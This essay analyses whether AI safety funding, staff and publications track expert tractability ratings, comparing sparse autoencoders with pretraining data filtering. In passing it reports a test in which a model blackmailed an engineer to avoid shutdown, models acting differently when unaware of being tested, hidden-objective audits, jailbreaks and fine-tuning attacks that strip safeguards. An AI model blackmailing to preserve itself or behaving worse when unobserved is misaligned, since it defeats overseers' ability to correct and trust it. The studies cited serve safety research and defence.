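Some funders need to know how much more valuable one project is than another, even if nobody can observe the value directly. They can ask people for ratios. If a researcher says that grant A is worth ten times as much as grant B, and B five times as much as grant C, then A should be worth 50 times as much as C. Asking about A and C directly shows whether the answers are consistent.

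Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers for the relative values of nine large grants. In a check of five grants and five researchers, the 90% intervals that the same researcher gave for the same grant under two methods didn't overlap in nine of 25 cases. This would have been rare if both sets of intervals had been well calibrated.

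An earlier exercise by Sempere, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), had similar problems. Six researchers from the effective altruism community each spent one to two hours comparing 15 research documents. Their answers varied widely between researchers, and also when the same person answered similar questions. One thought the best document was worth about 100,000 times as much as the worst, while another put the ratio in the trillions.

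The task was unusually hard because the documents were very different from one another, and an hour or two is not long. Sempere thinks quick comparisons can help identify disagreements but recommends slower methods for weighty decisions, such as modelling how each grant would have its effect. These exercises also test only consistency. Researchers could agree perfectly about the value of a grant and still be wrong, and nobody has a correct answer to compare their judgements with.

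### Predictions by language models

Narrow questions in AI research offer quicker feedback. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether people and models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. For 45 difficult pairs of ideas about language processing, groups of five experts spent more than 45 minutes in total on each prediction. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained for the task was right 64% of the time. With 45 pairs, each figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. Ordinary models such as OpenAI's o3 also did no better than chance on the wider set of pairs.

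Training seems to make a large difference. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's accuracy on such pairs from 20.1% to 77.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The trained model did about 27 points better than guessing.

Models can also predict the size of a result. In *TasteVal* (2026), they read a description of a machine-learning experiment and predicted its score. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. *TasteVal* repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate this minimum error. The best models have closed half the gap between a simple baseline's error and that minimum. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by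 about October 2030.

This could help a safety team choose its next experiment, but it is less useful for choosing between agendas, because too few agendas have been completed to provide training data for a model.

Scientists seem to know which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), specialists predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences and rated how feasible each prediction was. They were right only about 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time on the questions they considered most feasible and 5% on those they considered infeasible. Some AI models were slightly more accurate overall, but their own assessments were a much worse guide to which of their answers were right.

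A survey of safety agendas could ask experts how confident they are in each rating. Instead of asking about "significant, measurable advancements", it could ask for the probability of a specific outcome, such as an extra $10m getting a particular method into a deployed model within two years. A funder that then paid for some of the work could check the predictions against the results and learn which experts to trust.

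## Do money, staff and papers follow tractability?

Experts think extra money would achieve a lot in some safety agendas and much less in others. If funders and researchers shared those views and acted on them, the highly rated agendas would be attracting money and people. Nobody publishes a full account of who works on what, so this section uses grants, staff and papers as rough measures of investment, though each misses a large part of the field.

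### Grants

The broadest public list of safety grants is part of a timeline of the field that runs from 2005 to June 2026. It has 79 entries worth about $764m, with $415m from philanthropists, $339m from governments and $9m from an industry fund. Some entries, such as C$50m over five years for Canada's AI safety institute, are announced budgets rather than money spent.

About $326m went to field-building, which includes fellowships and funds that pass money on to smaller projects. Evaluations got $97m, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, while interpretability got only about $1m. A further $84m has no specific research topic.

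These totals depend heavily on how the timeline's author labelled each grant. The budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office count as evaluations, and make up $66m of the $97m. The £100m that Britain gave to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute counts as field-building, although the institute is best known for testing models. Moving that entry would raise the total for evaluations to about $222m.

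The interpretability figure is far too low to measure investment. A separate count of safety organisations in 2025 lists about 120 people at organisations classed under interpretability, or about 50 without Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire. Split among those 50, the $1m total for all years would come to about $20,000 each.

Most of the money for interpretability is probably listed under other labels or missing from the list. A grant for the general support of a research group may carry a broader label. Anthropic pays its own interpretability team, but the list leaves out company budgets. It also leaves out venture capital, which the timeline records separately because investors expect a return. Goodfire alone raised $50m in venture capital. The timeline's author calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants at the field's average rate. Another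 $37m or so in grants would close that gap, less than Goodfire raised.

Even the philanthropic entries are incomplete. They include $177m from Coefficient Giving, whose yearly totals add up to about $304m. The sources of money are also changing. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as sources of safety funding, and the list includes neither.

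### Staff

The count of organisations puts technical safety staff at about 600 in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Roughly 500 more people work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The exact count of technical staff is 620, but the list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff and with 40, so the total should be 580 or 610.

The list has only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue of safety agendas counts more than 500 people on behavioural training alone, most of them in post-training teams at AI companies. Both figures can be reasonable, because the first covers people in recognised safety organisations and teams, while the second covers anyone who trains commercial models to behave better. The field has well over 1,000 people if that training counts as safety research, and 600 if it doesn't.

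The count of organisations is a poor guide to how staff divide between agendas, because it assigns each organisation only one subject. It counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability staff, although the company also works on oversight and evaluations, among other things. The count probably misses many academics too. One academic objected that plenty of safety research is done by groups that don't use the label, and the author agreed that the figure really measures people at safety organisations.

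Arb Research's catalogue estimates staff by agenda, but the ranges are wide, such as 5 to 50 people for control research and 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring. The previous edition, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, estimated that a small agent foundations group had 1 to 10 staff. Alex Altair, who leads the group, corrected this to an average of two for the year. Two is within the range, but a funder would see an agenda with two people very differently from one with ten.

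### Papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, as well as a preprint server for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They found 80 relevant papers and put each in the best-fitting category.

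| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

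The first two categories account for 50 of the 80 papers. One company can strongly affect a count this small, and Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers.

The count leaves out research that the companies did not publish. A company may hold back a result because competitors could use it to build better models, because it would show attackers how to get round a safeguard, or because writing a paper takes time. Delaney and colleagues think this affects some categories more than others. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while robustness research may help attackers, so the true gap between the two is probably smaller than 19 papers to 10.

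The zero for multi-agent safety, the study of risks from interactions between AI systems, is also misleading, because the companies did some work of this kind, although it was scarce. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. The search missed this work because the titles lacked the right keywords, the first author worked elsewhere or the company's website didn't link to the paper. Senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such research.

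Arb Research's catalogue covers the whole field for the year to 30 November 2025, including both papers and blog posts. According to its *Methodology* page, it contains about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the field grew and partly because the compilers looked harder. They estimate that the field grows by only around 20% a year. They used only public information, and they admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things somebody can already write a paper about. The same paper can appear under several agendas.

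The timeline's author searched the same preprint server for safety phrases and found 351 papers from 2021, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025. The 74% increase from 2024 to 2025 is much faster than the growth in staff, which suggests that many of the papers come from people outside the organisations counted.

How papers are counted matters most for human feedback. A keyword search for that technique and its close relatives found 1,777 papers from 2025, while the catalogue lists 18 outputs under the most similar agenda. For interpretability, the figures are 657 and about 200. Human feedback therefore has nearly three times as many papers as interpretability in the keyword search, but less than a tenth as many outputs in the catalogue. Most of the 1,777 papers are probably ordinary engineering with a now-standard technique.

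Both counts may also miss work in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Much of this work comes from university groups, and there are no good figures for its funding.

### Eight agendas compared

The ratings that O'Brien and colleagues collected can be compared with the catalogue's figures and the company papers for eight agendas. The comparison excludes grants because too few have a usable label.

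| Agenda | Tractability (out of 5) | Promise rank (of 76) | Outputs, 2025 | Staff, 2025 | Company papers in the nearest category, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons | 4.33 | 2 | 6 | 10–50 | 9 (safety evaluations) |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4.25 | 3 | up to 31 | 30–210 | 9 (safety evaluations) |
| Tests of multi-agent systems | 4.14 | 7 | 12 | 10–15 | 0 (multi-agent safety) |
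| Applied interpretability | 4.00 | 13 | 3 | 30–60 | 19 (interpretability) |
| Control | 4.25 | 15 | 22 | 5–50 | 0 (control) |
| Data filtering | 3.50 | 38 | 4 | 10–50 | no category |
| Features and circuits | 3.17 | 60 | up to 77 | 100–300 | 19 (interpretability) |
| Feedback from AI models | 2.80 | 69 | 8 | 50–150 | 31 (human feedback) |

Some of these matches are closer than others:

- Control means the same thing in all three sources, and the survey's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers are close to the catalogue's tests for weapons of mass destruction.
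- The survey treats deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion as one area. The closest match is three catalogue agendas put together. Since papers and people can appear in more than one of them, the lower staff figure assumes complete overlap and the upper one assumes none.
- The survey's "multi-agent metrics and evaluations" corresponds to the catalogue's tools for aligning multiple AIs, which include test scenarios and audits.
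- Applied interpretability pairs the survey's area on validating and applying interpretability methods with what the catalogue calls pragmatic interpretability. The catalogue has other applied work, such as lie detectors, under separate headings, so three outputs is an undercount.
- Data filtering is a broader area in the survey, where it includes auditing data and using human feedback during a model's initial training.
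- Features and circuits combines the catalogue's entries on reverse engineering and sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders.
- Feedback from AI models is the loosest match. The survey asked about training a model on another model's judgements, while the catalogue's nearest agenda covers all AI-generated training data for alignment.

Across the eight agendas, the rank correlation between tractability and outputs is about zero. Leaving out features and circuits raises it to about 0.4. An overall figure that changes this much because there are so few agendas means little, and the individual cases are more informative.

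### Where the underfunding claim fits

Multi-agent safety fits the claim best. All five of the survey's areas on interactions between AI systems rank in the top 18. Yet the catalogue lists only 10 to 15 people working on tools for this research and about 10 on the theory, with 12 outputs each. The count of organisations lists just 11 people in the whole subject. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, the survey's $10m over two years would pay for 20 people and more than double the number working on the tools. Adding 20 people to the 100 to 300 who work on features and circuits would make much less difference.

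Experts didn't rate every multi-agent area highly. Two survey areas on designing incentives and communication between agents rank 56th and 64th, mainly because experts thought them less important. A funder who accepts the ratings should therefore fund tests and security in multi-agent systems before more theory of incentives.

Applied interpretability also fits. Experts rated it well above work that breaks models down into features and circuits, but it has far fewer outputs in the catalogue. Even if half the outputs on lie detectors and on monitoring concepts inside a model counted as applied, it would have 14, against as many as 77 for features and circuits. A funder who looked only at the total for interpretability might conclude that the subject had enough money and cut the part that experts favour. However, experts disagreed sharply about features and circuits. That work had the second-largest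 variance in the survey, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for importance, so some of the seven raters must have thought it very valuable.

Tests for dangerous capabilities fit less well, despite having some of the highest ratings. O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as still underfunded relative to its importance, based on the ratings and on written comments. In those comments, five of the 31 respondents who favoured such approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. But the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research have about 100 technical staff between them, and the catalogue lists more than 180 outputs on evaluations of all kinds. Most of the $97m in grants arrived around the time of the survey or after it, so some respondents may have been responding to a shortage that funders were already starting to fix.

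Weapons tests may still be an exception, with only six outputs. But papers are a particularly poor measure of this agenda, because researchers have good reason not to publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could itself be useful to someone building one.

Control shows how quickly a gap can close. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it up to July 2024. By November 2025 the catalogue listed 22 outputs and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those involved. Experts rated its tractability at 4.25 during this growth. It is hard to say whether control is still short of people, because it would be neglected with 5 staff but fairly well supported with 50.

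### Attention despite low ratings

Human feedback had more company papers than any other category, but the survey areas closest to it have middling or low ratings. Several of these areas are ways to oversee models whose work people can't easily check. In debate, two models argue and a person judges. In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, and developers train a stronger model to imitate the team.

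| Method | Importance | Tractability | Promise rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 | 3.13 | 63 |
| Feedback from AI models | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |

Recursive reward modelling is similar to amplification, but uses AI assistants to help people judge a stronger model's work. The category containing the 31 company papers also includes ordinary training on human preferences, so the count doesn't show how much attention each method received. It is better evidence that companies published a lot on feedback in general than that they put a lot into amplification.

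Low tractability may mean only that earlier work has used up the best opportunities, not that the work was a mistake. The importance ratings help to separate these possibilities, because they concern the value of solving the whole problem, which shouldn't fall as more people work on it. Amplification scored 4.00 for importance, so experts thought it worthwhile but hard to advance with $10m. Feedback from AI models scored only 3.10 because experts doubted that even a full solution would prevent much severe harm, so crowding can't be the whole explanation for its low tractability.

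### Marginal ratings and total counts

None of this shows whether the field divides its resources well, because experts rated what another $10m would achieve, while the counts measure how much work is already going on. If the field met the equal-return condition, ratings would be equal across agendas, but headcounts could still vary widely. A correlation of zero between ratings and headcounts is therefore compatible with either a perfect or a bad division of money.

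A strong positive correlation would not prove that the division was right, either. An agenda could have the most staff and the highest rating and still be underfunded, if it had more promising work than even a large budget could cover. The spread in the ratings is better evidence of a mismatch, though much of it could be due to chance.

The sources also end at different dates: the company papers in July 2024, the survey in March 2025 and the catalogue in November 2025. An agenda that looks neglected in the company papers may have grown by the time of the catalogue, as control did.

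The counts are also least informative about some of the work most likely to be neglected. The catalogue excludes secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, so it has no good match for the security areas that experts considered important but difficult. It also has no entry for replication. According to Irregular, AI security lacks common tools such as shared resources and assessment protocols. A shortage of this kind of work may not show up in paper counts, because people who maintain a shared tool may never write a paper.

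Repeating the survey would be a better test than comparing more totals. If the same experts rated the same areas again, and funders reported what they had spent on each in the meantime, the results would show how ratings change with spending. Evaluations would be a good place to start. A lower tractability rating after the new grants would suggest that funders had closed most of the gap, and one still near 4.25 that there was room for more.

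## Did sparse autoencoders draw more work than data filtering, and which delivered more?

The *Shallow review* lists 44 outputs from 2025 on sparse coding (the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders) and four on data filtering. Experts had rated filtering higher. Researchers have tested both methods on practical tasks, so a funder can compare results as well as ratings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

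When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it may reflect several unrelated ideas.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations, x, from the few entries that are not:

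x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns in training and that represents one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active in the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of too many features at once. Some of Google DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma had about 131,000 features. Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to question marks and another to talk of violence.

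The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) described the technique as an effective way to discover such features. According to the catalogue's page on *Sparse Coding*, the long-term hope was to break a model's activity into its basic components and use them to identify deception and other misbehaviour. An auditor could then check whether a feature for deception was active while the model gave a reassuring answer.

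Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so it is hard to tell whether the features match them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data, so practical tests are a better guide to whether the method is useful.

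### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users with harmful intentions. They took harmful and harmless requests from public datasets and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only for a word count of the text.

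The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, drawn from different collections and with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to generalize better to the new prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

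| Classifier | Prompts like those in training | New collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Each score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

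The test was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The autoencoders had helped the researchers notice that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could do well just by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. A linear probe also needs labelled examples, which an auditor doesn't have if they don't know what a model is hiding.

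Other tests of sparse autoencoders were also discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting poor-quality data. They recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early successes kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

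Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them. This is more persuasive than it would be from a rival group, because they had spent much of their own time on sparse autoencoders. They still expected the method to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring failures that nobody understands.

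### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers start with a concrete safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it and try the simplest methods first. The team thought it had made a mistake in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt activations, because nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features became useful.

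Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the auditors suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the rate of such behaviour rose to about 8% when the auditors subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it.

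The best evidence for sparse autoencoders also comes from auditing. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't isolate what the autoencoders added. But autoencoders seem best suited to this kind of problem, because auditors can't train a probe for an objective they haven't thought of. The DeepMind team counts extracting a hidden goal among the method's successes, along with discovering that models have internal signs of whether they know facts about a particular person or place.

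The catalogue lists the experiment under *Pragmatic interpretability* instead of sparse coding. The 44 sparse coding outputs therefore omit one of the strongest practical results for sparse autoencoders but include several papers that criticise the method.

A fairer test would have auditors examine many models with known hidden behaviours, both with and without sparse autoencoders. That became easier in March 2026, when Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 such models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. If autoencoders helped auditors find behaviours they would otherwise miss, the large investment in them would look much better than it does from the harmful-request test.

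Some researchers object to judging basic science by its results on today's tasks. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of DeepMind's essay argues that people can hardly ever foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. This unpredictability is a good reason to fund some basic research on how models work, but a weaker reason to put so much of the money into one technique, since the same uncertainty applies to its alternatives.

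### How *Deep Ignorance* removed dangerous knowledge

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Developers can later train it to refuse dangerous requests or try to make it forget what it knows, but these changes are often easy to undo. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps have usually been enough to remove the safeguards.

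In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien who led the expert survey), Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering lasts longer. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for some models and, for others, a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter had up to two stages. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". A small language model could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The strongest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase with better-quality text. A weaker version used the second stage in the final phase and removed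 5% of the documents there. The researchers replaced what they removed so that all the models trained on the same amount of text.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, even with both stages. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biology, which didn't show the model the possible answers.

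The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't undo the effect of filtering either, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

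These attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could easily run them for longer. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that getting the text would be harder. The public dataset used in the attacks, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise.

Filtering also failed in some important ways:

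- If the prompt contained the dangerous information, the filtered models could use it. An AI agent that searches the web might therefore find what its training left out, although a person with the same search tool could find it too.
- Circuit breaking helped against that attack, but no combination of defences survived when the researchers both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.
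- An attempt to go further and teach the models false biology brought no clear benefit, and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

All the models were far less capable than the best models of the time. The tests also used multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* is a strong result at stage 1 (an effect on a small model) of the five stages for alignment methods.

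### Company experiments and stories about good AI

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter cut the model's above-chance accuracy by a third. Scores on the tests of useful abilities did not fall significantly.

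This supports the finding that developers can remove dangerous knowledge without much harm to the rest, but the effect was modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would survive further training. They also found that the classifier that did best on artificial examples made the results slightly worse when they added it to the filter for real training data.

Several other companies have mentioned filtering, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked. So filtering may have reached stage 4, use in a deployed model, without enough public evidence for outsiders to judge it.

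Anthropic has since studied an alternative that keeps dangerous knowledge but confines it to one part of the model. In December 2025, researchers made that part easy to delete after training, and in July 2026 the company described modules that it could switch on or off. A vetted biologist could then use a version with the knowledge while the public used one without it.

Filtering seems to work less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* removed unsafe web text, rewrote some of it in a safer form and added examples of refusals. *Deep Ignorance* tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones. The paper's explanation is that precise facts come from few documents, while a model can pick up a rude or obliging manner from almost anywhere.

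Adding training text may work better than removing it for changing a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices | On topics without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
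| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training data. After both models had the same later training in safety and helpfulness, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. It lost at most four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. But choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, so the 9% is weak evidence of how a capable agent would act.

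Anthropic has tried the idea on much stronger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written principles for its behaviour, and on stories about admirable AIs. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it now uses such documents, along with other training, to align Claude. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could learn different values from it if they had first been trained on different specifications of their intended values.

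This is much better evidence of practical use than exists for filtering, but crediting all of it to filtering would be misleading. Both methods draw on the insight that pretraining shapes a model in ways that are hard to change later, but filtering removes dangerous knowledge, while the other method gives the model better examples of how to behave.

### Comparing the results

Data filtering has produced the stronger safeguard so far, with far fewer papers. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers explore models, but simpler tools have often done as well or better on tasks both can perform.

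| | Sparse coding | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, 2025 | 44 | 4 |
| Staff, 2025 | 50–100 | 10–50 |
| Main target | Hidden goals and deception | Misuse of dangerous knowledge |
| Best practical result | Helped auditors find a hidden objective | Resisted 10,000 steps of hostile training |
| Main disappointment | Lost to linear probes at detecting harmful requests | Could not stop a model from using information in a prompt |

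The 11-to-1 ratio in outputs exaggerates the difference in effort. By the staff estimates, sparse coding could have between one and ten times as many people as filtering. Filtering papers also tend to be larger projects. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to train each model, or $50,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. A student can study sparse autoencoders on a free model for much less, so the same budget may produce many more papers on them.

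The ratio also depends on how the catalogue groups outputs. It lists five on making open models safer (mostly through pretraining data), four on how stories about AI affect AI, and two on other ways of guiding pretraining. Adding these to filtering would give at most 15 outputs and cut the ratio to about three to one. Even this smaller ratio is only rough, because the catalogue also lists work closely related to sparse coding under other categories.

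A bigger difficulty in comparing the two methods is that they protect against different harms. A perfect filter could keep knowledge of biological weapons out of a model but would not reveal whether the model was deceiving its developers. A funder who worries mainly about deception could reasonably spend more on sparse autoencoders, despite their poor record, if the autoencoders might find something other methods would miss. Their popularity was also easier to defend before the negative results. An agenda with a 5% chance of making models fully understandable might deserve more money than one almost certain to remove some dangerous knowledge.

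The case for moving money is therefore strongest within interpretability, where linear probes and steering vectors address some of the same problems as sparse autoencoders, cost less and have beaten them in direct comparisons. Moving money from autoencoders to filtering is harder to justify, because funders would have to decide whether deception is worse than bioterrorism and whether filtering researchers could use more money well. They probably could, since nobody has published a test of how well filtering resists hostile training in a frontier model.

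### Does prestige explain the gap?

Interpretability was glamorous. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes "enormous hype" and growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Trying to understand how a model thinks also makes a better story than removing documents from its training data. But people may have joined the field because the work was prestigious, seemed important or was easy to start, and a count of papers can't separate these reasons.

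Biologists have studied a similar pattern in much more detail. Most research on human genes concerns a small minority of them, even though modern experiments routinely link neglected genes to disease. In 2018, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues at Northwestern University showed that they could predict the number of papers about a gene from a small set of its physical, chemical and biological properties and what scientists knew about related genes in other animals. Many of these properties had made a gene easier to study with older methods. They also found that junior scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to later run their own laboratory.

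In 2024 Reese Richardson, Stoeger and colleagues studied at what point in their research scientists drop neglected genes. In experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, neglected genes often stood out in the results but were not named in the title or abstract. Of 45 factors that might explain which genes scientists chose to name, 33 were associated with the choice. Papers on neglected genes may even have received more citations than others, so scientists were not simply choosing the genes that would bring them the most recognition. Familiarity, convenient tools and career worries may have mattered more.

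These studies suggest that the availability of tools could explain much of the gap in research between the two safety agendas. A researcher who wants to study sparse autoencoders can download them for Gemma, along with standard tests. Until *Deep Ignorance* released its models, few researchers outside the companies had anything comparable for filtering. Companies may also filter their data without publishing the details. Either a lack of tools or secrecy could lead to the same shortage of filtering papers as prestige would.

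The gene studies could also start from a nearly complete list of human genes and identify the ones biologists had ignored. Nobody has a similar list of the AI safety projects that researchers considered and dropped. Fellowship programmes could start one by asking applicants which projects they had rejected and why, and could then follow the applicants' careers. If people who chose filtering got fewer jobs than equally able people who chose interpretability, despite similar results, that would be good evidence that prestige was influencing what the field works on.

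A leading team at DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders, a fashionable method, after they failed practical tests. This is some evidence against a strong effect of prestige. In biology, by contrast, researchers have favored familiar genes for decades. If other groups keep producing dozens of papers a year on sparse autoencoders without better results in audits, prestige or habit will become a more likely explanation.

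## Do AI companies underfund tractable safety work?

Prestige may affect which projects researchers choose, but managers at AI companies decide which projects get staff and computing power. Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons a manager might back a line of safety research: it can improve the company's reputation, help the company comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They applied these to each of their 11 research categories, partly to allow for work that companies never publish. They left out the values of founders and staff because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice between categories.

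### Three incentives and four approaches

| Approach | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that break the law | Strong: models do what users ask |
| Interpretability | Weak with customers, stronger with recruits | May help with rules on explaining decisions, or hasten them | Indirect: understanding may lead to better designs |
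| Multi-agent safety | Weak: blame is hard to assign | Weak, for the same reason | Growing, as companies sell more agents |
| Model organisms | Weak or negative | Negative: may lead to new rules and lawsuits | Weak |

Training on human feedback does well on all three. Without it, a language model tends to continue a piece of text instead of answering the request in it, so the training makes the product much easier to sell. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the versions that already work. Debate and iterated amplification still needed years of research, and managers prefer quicker, surer results. Drug companies similarly prefer short cancer trials.

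Customers hardly notice progress in interpretability, though it impresses the engineers companies want to hire. If governments are going to make companies explain their models' decisions anyway, the company with the best interpretability tools will have an advantage, but better tools might also encourage governments to impose such rules. These incentives are modest, yet interpretability was the second-largest category of company papers, perhaps because of the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of them.

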